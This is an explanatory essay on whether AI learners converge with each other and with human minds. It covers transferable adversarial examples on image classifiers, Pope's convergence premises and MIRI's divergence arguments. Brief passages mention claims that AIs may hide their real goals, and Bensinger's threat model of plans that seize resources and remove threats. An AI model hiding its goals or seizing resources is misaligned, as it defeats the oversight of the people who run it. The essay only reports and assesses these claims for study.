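# Will general AI systems learn as humans do? The convergence argument and the evidence from transferable adversarial examples

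## The question and its terms

Most current AI systems learn their abilities from data instead of following rules written by programmers. People also learn much of what they can do, which raises the questions of how alike the two kinds of learning are and whether they will grow more alike as AI becomes more capable. The convergence view is that sufficiently general learning systems, including brains, end up alike. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that few learning processes can build a powerful mind, and that evolution and AI research have already found similar ones. The divergence view is that the first human-level AI will work very differently from human cognition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer Pope is responding to, pictures the possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny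 corner.

The dispute comes up mostly in work on AI safety. As Jacob Cannell argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), people's views of how the brain learns shape how much they expect future AI to differ from humans and which dangers they expect to follow from that difference.

Some of the evidence comes from a fault in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category such as "panda" or "school bus". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell the copy from the original. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich. The researchers also altered handwritten digits to mislead one network, then tested them on others that had different numbers of layers or had learned from different examples.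 Many of the digits misled those networks too.

If two networks make the same mistake on the same altered picture, they have presumably learned something in common that a person who reads the picture without trouble has presumably not learned. This result seems to be evidence that networks resemble each other and that they don't resemble people. Whether it supports either conclusion depends on the kind of resemblance meant, and distinguishing the kinds requires defining some terms.

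### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula. For an image, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write the network in their survey *Adversarial Examples* as $f(x) = f^{(k)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$, where $f^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the answer.

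A network's architecture is its fixed layout, which includes the number and kind of layers and how they connect. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of the image. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, so two networks can have the same architecture and differ in every weight. The largest network in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiments had about a billion weights.

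Weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them using a loss function, which gives each answer a number that is lower the better the answer is. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes learning as a search through all the functions open to the model for the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This search is usually done by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a very large number of times. Gradient descent is close to a universal standard for leading models, according to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*. Many scientists have long believed that brains cannot do anything like it, though others have proposed ways they might.

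The loss measures different things in different training paradigms. In labelled classification, it measures errors in the predicted category. In contrastive learning, which uses no labels, the loss falls when the network gives similar internal codes to two crops of the same photograph and dissimilar codes to crops of different photographs. In masked prediction, the training procedure hides part of the input, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts the hidden part.

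Training examples never fully determine how a learner should treat new cases. The numbers 1, 2, 4 can continue equally well with 8 (doubling each time) or 7 (adding one, then two, then three), and whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation is its inductive bias. Some of this bias comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so even before training it treats an ear in the top left corner much like one in the bottom right. Serban and colleagues attribute the bias to the designer's choice of which functions the model can express, but the training procedure can also favour some solutions over others.

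A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network or a brain encodes an input. In AlexNet, the representation of an image at the last layer before the category scores is a set of 4,096 numbers. Researchers can compare representations by checking which inputs produce similar activity, without looking at the final answer. Serban and colleagues use such a comparison to illustrate the fault in classifiers. In their example, two photographs of cars are nearly identical as pixels, but the second produces internal activity close to that for a dog, and the classifier labels it "dog".

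A system's learning dynamics are the order in which it learns things, the amount of data it needs, the stages it passes through, and what it forgets along the way. Two systems can acquire the same knowledge in quite different ways, so matching representations do not establish how either system learned.

Both views are about general systems, so "general" also needs a definition. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though our evolution never selected for it. In this sense, a system is general if one learning process makes it competent at many unforeseen tasks. A thousand separate programs for a thousand tasks would not be general, however good each was. Generality also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky, in an interview that Pope quotes, remarks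 that fully general humans would be as good at programming as they are at running or throwing. Pope replies that evolution gave people a learning process biased toward ancestral problems, which he thinks is much less limiting than a set of ancestral skills.

### Adversarial examples

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An adversarial attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the weights and $J$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the change

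$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Among all changes that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, $\delta^{*}$ is the one that most increases the model's loss. If the model classifies $x$ correctly but gets $x+\delta^{*}$ wrong, then $x+\delta^{*}$ is an adversarial example. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Without it, a picture of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon pasted over it would count as an adversarial example. Some researchers limit the straight-line distance between the two images, or the number of pixels changed, instead of the largest change to any one pixel. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

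Finding the exact maximum is hard for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut that takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel, whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker uses only these signs and changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, this made GoogLeNet, another well-known classifier, label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

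A toy classifier for four-pixel images multiplies the pixel values by the weights 1, −2, 1 and −1, adds the results, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero and "gibbon" if not. An image of a panda has the values 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, so the total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.4. The loss rises as the total falls, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker darkens the two pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and brightens the two with negative weights by the same amount, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The new total is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the classifier answers "gibbon".

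A change of 0.1 in four pixels is easy to spot. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays the same. If a model like this one has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, so with weights averaging 0.01 in size and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the total moves by about 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03.

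Classifiers also differ from people most plainly in how they respond to aimed and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, yet about half were still classified correctly. Aimed changes about one sixteenth as large, by the same measure, reduced accuracy to zero, even though anyone could still read the digits.

The one-step method is only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient gives the slope at the starting image and the slope may change as the image is altered. Attackers therefore often take many small steps. Small changes can still be visible. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a viewer notices at once, though the digits stay legible. They also tried adversarial training as a remedy, training the model on adversarial examples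 with the correct labels. Their digit classifier's error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A model that resists the attacks is called robust, although it can be robust against one budget and fail at a larger one.

An attacker may want any error at all, or one error in particular. The untargeted step above moves away from the correct label. For a targeted attack one picks a wrong label $t$ and moves toward it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

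$$\delta = -\,\epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

### Transfer

Both formulas require the weights of the model under attack, because the gradient depends on them. Although an adversarial example is tuned closely to the weights of one model (the source), it often also misleads another (the target), whose weights the attacker never used. This is called transfer. The target often has a different architecture, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes, and Serban and colleagues report that it need not be a neural network at all. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes scenarios in which transfer does not occur, and measured rates vary greatly from one pair of models to the next.

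Transfer is untargeted if the target model makes any error, and targeted if it makes the error that the attacker chose for the source model. Targeted transfer is much better evidence that the two models have something in common. A classifier with a thousand categories can mislabel a panda in 999 ways. A change that merely spoils the picture could cause any of these errors, so it would be a strange coincidence if the second network repeatedly produced the attacker's label, "gibbon". With only two categories the distinction disappears, as Yuan and colleagues observe, because there is only one wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which models misled by the same untargeted example often agree on the wrong label even though nobody chose it.

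Serban and colleagues think transfer suggests that different learning algorithms arrive at similar decision boundaries, the borders between the inputs a model puts in one category and those it puts in another. This claim is about what models have learned, which is only one of the things that might converge.

### Three things that may converge, and two comparisons

Systems can be alike in architecture, in what they learn, or in learning dynamics. Each kind of similarity can be assessed between two models or between a model and a human, so "will AI converge?" is six questions.

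| | Model with model | Model with human |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Do successful networks share a layout? | Is that layout like the brain's? |
| **What is learned** | Do two networks rely on the same features, group inputs alike and make the same mistakes? | Do a network and a person? |
| **Learning dynamics** | Do two networks acquire things in the same order, from similar amounts of data, with similar forgetting? | Does a network learn in the order, and from the amount of experience, that a child does? |

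The answers can differ. Suppose a mushroom society trains two networks, one convolutional and one a transformer, on the same 50,000 photographs to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. One member took all the pictures of poisonous species, and his camera adds a green tint too faint for anyone to notice. Both networks learn to rely on the tint because it predicts the correct label every time. The society's best forager instead judges by the gills and the ring on the stem.

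The two networks now have different architectures but have learned the same things, including a tint that the forager never learned to use. Removing the tint from a photograph of a death cap makes both networks classify the mushroom as edible, but the forager would still avoid it. The tint is a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

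Suppose the society then collects new photographs from many cameras and retrains both networks, and they now rely on gills and rings. What they have learned matches what the forager knows, at least on this task, but their learning dynamics still differ from hers. The networks went through 50,000 labelled pictures in random order, several times over, while she learned from a few hundred mushrooms across several autumns, starting with the deadly ones. Two convolutional networks with the same architecture would also learn different features if one were trained on the tinted pictures and the other on the new ones.

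Transfer between trained networks bears directly on only one of the six questions, whether models learn the same things as other models. The attacks are made on networks that have finished training, so transfer is weak evidence about the order in which they learned anything. When the source and target differ in architecture, transfer cannot show that architectures converge. If anything, it shows that networks can learn the same features without a common layout. The convergence and divergence views are both about models and people, so inferring that networks will resemble us because they resemble each other requires a further premise, for instance that whatever made the networks similar would affect a brain the same way. That premise is false in the mushroom case, where a quirk of one camera made the networks similar but had no effect on the forager.

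## Why general learners might resemble each other

Several essays supply parts of the argument that general learners end up alike. Put together, they give four premises:

1. Systems become general by scaling up a simple learning process on rich data, not by accumulating special-purpose parts.
2. Few learning processes can do this with the computing power and data that actually exist.
3. Evolution and AI researchers both searched for such a process, and they found similar ones.
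4. Similar learners that train on similar data end up with similar minds.

Premises 1 and 2 extend the argument to future AI systems. Without them, today's networks might happen to resemble brains while the first human-level AI did not.

### Simple learners and scale

Cannell's 2015 essay compares two theories of the brain. Under the evolved modularity theory, popular in evolutionary psychology, the mind is a collection of innate programs that each evolved for one task, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. Cannell defends what he calls the universal learning hypothesis, in which the genome supplies the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

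His main reason is how little the genome can specify. It could list every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to build large regions by repeating simple patterns, and the 200 million neurons of the primary visual cortex may need no more genetic instruction than a much smaller region. Studies of unusual brains also support his view. In a 2000 study, researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed edge detectors like those of the visual cortex and gave the animals some sight. Some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes process these sounds largely in their "visual" cortex.

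The rewired ferret cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex, though Cannell suspects the crude surgery was to blame. He also grants that anatomists keep finding the same regions doing the same jobs in the same places, which seems to favour innate modules. The independent researcher Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, gives this evidence much more weight. The primary visual cortex has a dense fourth layer, while deep output layers dominate the motor areas. Seol takes these differences to mean that different kinds of thinking need different structures. Transformers, by contrast, repeat the same block throughout.

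The ferret results and the anatomical evidence are compatible, because a region's starting layout can suit its usual input and still let it learn less well from another. Premise 1 then holds for the brain in a weaker form, in which a general learning process starts with some useful biases. Those biases matter most when data are scarce. Seol's example is the convolutional network, which reached strong image recognition with a fraction of the data that later architectures required.

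The best-known case for premise 1 in AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019). He reviews seventy years of research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and a more general method that used far more computation overtook those systems. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

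Sutton's examples support the premise that simple methods succeed by scaling better than they support the conclusion that AI will resemble people. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, with little learning, and its critics complained that people didn't play chess that way. Sutton adds that researchers kept trying to build systems that worked as they thought their own minds worked, and that this proved counterproductive. A supporter of convergence can answer that these researchers copied the contents of human thought, or their theories of it, when they should have copied the process that produces it. Sutton himself wants agents that "can discover like we can". But the chess program, though never general, used a simple method that scaled past human ability without coming to work like a human.

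Pope's strongest example is the transformer. Researchers designed it for language, yet with almost no changes it also learns to recognise images, process audio and play games. The version for images, the vision transformer, treats patches of a picture much as a language model treats words. Pope concludes that the two models differ mostly in their data. Similarly, he thinks the main architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably scale. Seol replies that reusing one design across AI shows that the design is convenient, not that seeing and speaking require the same structure. This is fair, but premise 1 only requires one structure to be good enough at both, and the transformer evidently is.

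### Whether few learners work

Pope responds to Yudkowsky's picture of an enormous space of possible minds with a geometric analogy. Almost every possible list of pixel values looks like television static, and real photographs occupy a thin, folded sheet within the space of all lists. Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to specify a small move along it. Pope claims that the powerful minds we could build soon also form a thin manifold within the space of conceivable minds, and that the learning processes able to produce them form a much thinner one.

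A thin region of mind space can still be long, just as a wire strung across a warehouse has almost no volume but reaches from one wall to the other. Even if the minds we can build all lie along a few thin strands, human minds could be at one end of a strand and the first human-level AI at the other. The geometry supports Pope's immediate point, that the size of mind space is a poor guide to how different AI will be. To show that AI will be close to us, he needs evidence about which learning processes work.

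As part of his evidence, Pope lists eleven cleverer methods that researchers have tried. They have given networks access to their own weights, trained networks to train other networks, evolved architectures by simulated natural selection, and replaced gradient descent with learning rules modelled on real neurons. Pope writes that these mostly don't work very well, and that the standard approach leads because nobody has found a better one despite much effort. He names one exception, a method in which language models rewrite their own training data during reinforcement learning, and points out that it fits easily into the standard approach.

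The rules on the list that are modelled on neurons are a problem for his argument. If few learning rules work and the brain uses one of them, these rules ought to do well, but by his account they mostly haven't. He could answer that they are poor copies of the brain's rule, but then nobody knows whether the brain's rule resembles gradient descent either.

The list also depends on when it was compiled. In 1995, it could have included neural networks. They had worked on small problems since the 1980s but, as Cannell recalls, they scaled badly and no theory suggested that they would ever scale well. Faster hardware and better training methods later made them scale. Some of Pope's eleven failures may also succeed after similar advances.

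#### Nature, hardware or imitation

Hardware may also explain why the transformer won. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, so each step must wait for the previous one. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) credits this parallelism with making training possible at an unprecedented scale. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) explains the transformer's success by the "hardware lottery", the hypothesis that an algorithm often wins because it suits the available machines and not because it is better in theory. Transformers turn their computation into matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do extremely well, and the speed hides how much data they need. Seol agrees with this explanation. Both works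 promote rivals to the transformer, which is a reason for caution when they attribute its success to luck, but the mechanism they describe is real.

If the hardware lottery is right, premise 2 may be true without supporting the convergence view. The premise is that few processes work under real limits, but a warehouse of GPUs has different limits from a brain, which is made of slow cells and runs on very little energy. Each set of limits could allow only a few learners, and those learners could differ between the two. Laboratories also imitate each other. Once chips, software and expertise all suit one design, a laboratory with a better idea has to beat years of tuning, so ten laboratories using transformers don't count as ten independent discoveries.

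One way to tell a law of nature from a habit is to see what happens when the pressures change. Language models now have to handle very long texts, which is where the transformer is most expensive. In its attention layers, the model stores a record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and compares each new token with all of them. The number of comparisons needed to read a text therefore grows with the square of its length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many. The main alternative, a state-space layer, keeps a running summary of fixed size. As *Priming* (2026) explains, the two kinds of layer differ fundamentally in how they store the past. In simplified form, a state-space layer updates its summary $h$ with each new input $x_t$ by

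$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $A_t$ controls how much of the old summary survives and $B_t$ controls how the new input enters. The work per token stays constant however long the text is, but the layer can't go back and look up a particular earlier word.

Whether architectures are converging depends on how closely one looks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the transformer as the basis of all modern language models, and the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) finds that the core design has changed less than the scale, the data and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. But in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the designs of 58 published models in more detail and found them becoming more varied. None of the six models from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid,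 meaning a model that mixes different ways of storing or consulting earlier text. Nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 were hybrids, as were 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to late September).

Some of these hybrids only combine attention over nearby words with attention over the whole text, but others depart further from the transformer. Kimi K3, for example, has three layers that keep a running summary for every layer of attention. The movement isn't all in one direction, since the MiniMax models went from a hybrid to full attention and then to a mixture in which most layers consult only selected parts of the text. Tan and colleagues picked their models by hand and could include only those with published designs, so the exact proportions mean little. But hybrids went from none of the models to a majority in four years, so the field doesn't seem to have found a single design that works.

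All eleven leading open models in the comparison can still look up individual earlier tokens in some way. This may be a real constraint, since laboratories with a strong motive to save money have reduced this lookup without removing it. It may also be more imitation, since the eleven models come from only seven families. If it is a constraint, it makes AI less like people, who remember the gist of a long book but can't look up its forty-thousandth word. Seol, however, compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory for events. On that view, a hybrid model that keeps both a running summary and a searchable record is more like a whole brain than a pure transformer is. The analogy is loose, and Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude biological memory from their definition of memory.

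Automated search could in principle settle whether imitation explains the resemblance. If a program given no information about transformers searched a wide range of designs and still arrived at one, this would be strong evidence for premise 2. The searches that Tan and colleagues describe are much narrower. PostNAS starts from a trained transformer and selects which layers should keep full attention and what should replace it in the others. NAtS-L chooses between two operations for each token or chunk of text. In both cases, people chose the options and included attention among them. These searches can improve a transformer, but they can't show that an independent search would have found one.

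The convergence view is compatible with this variety if it is about the broad recipe and not the layout. Kimi K3 and a plain transformer are both deep stacks of layers trained by gradient descent to predict text. This reading makes Premise 2 easier to defend but less informative, because two systems can share that recipe and still differ in many other ways.

### Prediction with some reward

Pope sees the closest match between AI and the brain in the broad recipe for learning. In his account, both the brain and the leading AI systems learn mostly by prediction. The brain predicts its next sensory inputs, a language model predicts the next piece of text, and errors drive the learning in both. A relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, then directs the resulting knowledge towards useful ends. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about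 AI safety research, he called the degree of convergence "startling" and said the gap had just narrowed further. Human reward circuits work throughout life, whereas language models usually got their reinforcement learning at the end of training, but he said researchers had now tried using human preferences throughout a model's main training.

Pope argues that the match is impressive because these researchers were trying to build systems that were good at language, not to copy the brain. If two independent searches reach the same answer, there probably aren't many answers to find.

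But the searches were not fully independent. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of real neurons, and AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience ever since. Cannell gives an example, though he doesn't treat it as a problem. AI researchers learned about the rewired ferrets and the idea of a single cortical learning algorithm from a popular 2004 book, which he thinks probably helped prepare the field for deep learning. If AI researchers have been searching among designs similar to the brain, finding something brain-like is weaker evidence that good learners are rare.

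"Prediction plus some reward" is also a very loose description. It leaves out how the system adjusts its connections, what it predicts, how many examples it needs and what it is rewarded for. As one critic objected to a similar argument of Cannell's, it would fit an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, which nobody expects to think like a person. These details can also change quickly. Freethink's essay *There are no new ideas in AI* describes how recent reasoning models learn from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that check a model's answers. A child's rewards come from food, comfort and other people. Premise 3 seems right when stated as broadly as Pope states it, but most of what would make a mind humanlike is in the details it leaves out.

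### Similar data, similar minds

Some researchers think the learner's design hardly matters. James Betker, who had trained many image and text generators at OpenAI, wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) that they all kept becoming alike. Given enough weights and enough training on the same data, he wrote, convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers. In his view, architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently a model approximates its dataset, and the dataset determines how the model behaves.

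Betker gives no measurements, so this is an expert's impression. Freethink's essay cites some history in support, linking each major advance in AI to the first large-scale use of a new source of data, such as labelled photographs or web text. But each new source also needed hardware and architectures that could absorb it, so the history can't show whether the data, the hardware or the architectures caused the advances. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) adds a little statistical evidence. In text from six models, the frequency of the $r$-th most common token closely follows $1/(r+q)^s$, where $q$ and $s$ are constants, and the curves differ less between companies than between subjects. Any model that had learned to imitate ordinary writing would presumably produce similar curves, however it worked inside.

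Pope supports premise 4 with two technical papers, which he takes to show that networks with similar training vary little inside.

#### Joining halves of different networks

The first paper is about a practical nuisance. If one trains the same network twice from different random weights, both copies work equally well, but they use different internal codes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, noticed that the codes are often nearly rotated versions of each other. Rotation changes every coordinate and leaves the angles alone. They therefore picked a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by the cosine of the angle between its code and the code of each anchor:

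$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big).$$

Here $e_x$ is the network's code for input $x$, and $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors. Suppose one network encodes a picture as (1, 0) and an anchor as (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A second network whose codes are rotated by 90 degrees encodes them as (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosine is still 0.6.

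With this shared description, one can join the front half of one network, which encodes the input, to the back half of another, which produces the answer, without further training. If the joined network works, the two originals must have arranged their inputs in much the same way. This worked well for networks that differed only in their random start. When compressing and rebuilding images, intact networks had an average error of 2.8 and joined ones 8.2. Joining networks using the raw codes instead gave an error of about 100.

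Networks with different architectures matched less well. A transformer's back half scored 78.9 out of 100 at sorting photographs into a thousand categories when joined to its own front half, but 30.8 when joined to the front half of a convolutional network. Random guessing would score about 0.1, so the two networks shared a great deal, but joining them still lost more than half of the score. Moschella and colleagues suspect that the convolutional network needed more anchors, which would make part of the loss an artefact of the method. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same back half scored only 48.3 with the front half of a smaller transformer.

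Training the models on different data also weakened the match. The researchers took four models of the same type, each trained on one language, and trained a classifier on top of the English model to tell good reviews from bad. The classifier scored 90.1 with the English model, 82.8 with the Spanish, 78.5 with the French and 65.7 with the Japanese. Guessing would score about 50. The anchors were machine translated, so poor translations may account for some of the drop.

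The result that most favours convergence comes from another experiment, in which researchers trained about 2,000 networks on a single task with different numbers of layers, training methods and other settings. As a network's accuracy rose during training, so did its similarity to one successful reference network, with an average correlation of 0.955. If this held generally, better systems would be more alike, which is close to what the convergence view predicts, but the experiment only covered networks trained on the same small dataset.

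Shared architecture can also produce similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored higher on a standard measure of similarity than trained ones.

#### Training in forty dimensions

Pope's second paper is Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. Training a network with 28.5 million weights means moving through a space of 28.5 million dimensions. Li and colleagues trained such a network normally and saved a copy of its weights after each pass through the data. They then calculated the forty directions that best captured the path the weights had taken, returned to the same starting weights $w_0$, and trained again while moving only along those directions:

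$$w = w_0 + s_1 p_1 + s_2 p_2 + \dots + s_{40}\, p_{40}.$$

The directions $p_1$ to $p_{40}$ stay fixed, so training adjusts only the forty numbers $s_1$ to $s_{40}$. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the restricted network reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. Ten other architectures gave similar results.

Pope describes this as training an ImageNet classifier with forty parameters out of nearly thirty million. He seems to have combined two results. In the 2021 version of the paper, the network with 28.5 million weights learned CIFAR-100, while training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, used a different network and took 120 directions. The slip hardly matters, because 120 is also a tiny number.

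The researchers could choose the forty directions only after a long ordinary training run that used every weight, and they restarted from the same point as that run. The experiment therefore shows that one network's path through training stays close to the space spanned by those directions, but not that a network with a different random start would follow the same ones.

Random directions do much worse than directions taken from an earlier training run. For a small network on the ten-category CIFAR-10, fifteen directions from a previous run gave 85.2% accuracy, while 7,982 random directions gave 58.4% in earlier work that Li and colleagues cite. The fifteen directions already contained much of what the network needed to learn. Pope infers that the technique would produce a manifold of possible minds with at most forty dimensions. This is correct for one starting point and one set of directions,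 and he allows that ordinary training is much less restricted. But Li and colleagues never compare what two networks have learned, so their paper can't support Pope's claim that internal representations vary little between models.

#### From networks to people

Both papers compare only artificial networks, and those networks share most of their data or their design. Pope allows for this when he writes that few degrees of freedom remain once the learning process and the data are fixed. To extend premise 4 to people, he argues that powerful AI systems in the near future will learn mostly from text that people wrote, which should make them more like us than their learning process alone would. Cannell goes further and regards language models as distillations of human brains. In distillation, engineers train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, and the student often picks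 up much of what the teacher has learned.

This is the best argument for expecting AI to resemble people in particular, and it depends very little on whether evolution and AI research found the same kind of learner. It also has an obvious gap, because text is what human minds produce, not what they learn from. A child learns from sights, sounds, touch and other people for years before reading anything, and much of what goes on in her head is never written down. If Betker is right that a model becomes its dataset, then a language model becomes something like the written record. Neither of Pope's papers tests how much of a mind models have actually learned from its writing.

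Pope has argued for convergence both more strongly and more weakly than this. In a Twitter reply that Rob Bensinger copied into the comments under his MIRI essay on AGI ruin, Pope doubted that a general intelligence could exist if it worked on principles fundamentally different from the human brain's. Later in the thread, he wondered whether it was worth writing a full argument that biological and artificial networks share their inductive biases. He expected to find evidence on both sides, with "a small/moderate advantage for the 'convergence' side". He didn't expect the evidence to justify an extreme position, and he expected its implications for AI safety to be unclear.

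## Why human-level AI might be unlike a human mind

Yudkowsky expects the thoughts of an AI to have very little in common with ours. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe published by MIRI, he wrote that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Even if someone could see past its billions of numbers, he wrote, what they found would very likely not translate into human thinking.

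Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI support this view with three arguments that people often treat as one. They argue that many kinds of mind are possible, that brains and AI systems develop under different conditions, and that a system can predict people without working as they do.

### Counting possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds. All of humanity is a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. Most of the map consists of minds we wouldn't recognise as people. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some very old molecular machinery.

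The essay concluded only that any claim about what all minds do has up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ chances to be false, because a trillion bits can describe that many different minds. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be humanlike, but it doesn't tell us which of the possible minds engineers will build. Bensinger's 2023 essay on AGI ruin addresses that question. He imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhuman feat, such as simulating a whole human brain at high speed. He thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because most such plans involve seizing resources and removing threats. He also thinks current AI research is on course to produce something closer to these random plans than to the plans of very clever humans.

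But counting possibilities gives a probability only if there is a rule for weighting them. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius $r$, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord (a straight line from one point on the circle to another). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to work it out:

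- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If the triangle has a corner at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point is within $r/2$ of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
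- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. It must again be within $r/2$ of the centre, but now areas matter, and the probability is $\pi (r/2)^2 / \pi r^2 = 1/4$.

All three methods choose the chord "at random", but they give different answers because each treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value. Similarly, the share of possible minds that are humanlike depends on how we weight them. We could weight minds by how short their descriptions are, by how often random parameters in a network would produce them, or by how likely a company is to train them.

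*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an example in which counting the possible solutions is a very bad way to predict what a network will learn. The paper argues against the claim that AIs will probably hide their real goals, but the example applies to other counting arguments too. Researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits using 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, so a function could get all 992 examples right and give any answers to the rest. Nearly every function that fits the examples is therefore useless on new sums, yet the network learned to do new sums. Networks can also learn the useless functions, since in other experiments researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

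So training strongly favours some solutions over others, and a raw count ignores this. But solutions that work on new cases need not be human ones. The mushroom society's first two networks would also have done well on new photographs, as long as the same man took the pictures of poisonous species.

A commenter on the Bertrand post defended counting possible AIs, arguing that under any weighting, those with goals friendly to humans will get a tiny share unless very specific information is built in. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because natural selection favoured legs. The author still thinks counts are some evidence, but weaker the further they are from how AI systems are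 actually trained. This seems right. A count gives us reason to ask what mechanism would make AI humanlike, and once someone proposes one, the argument should be about that mechanism.

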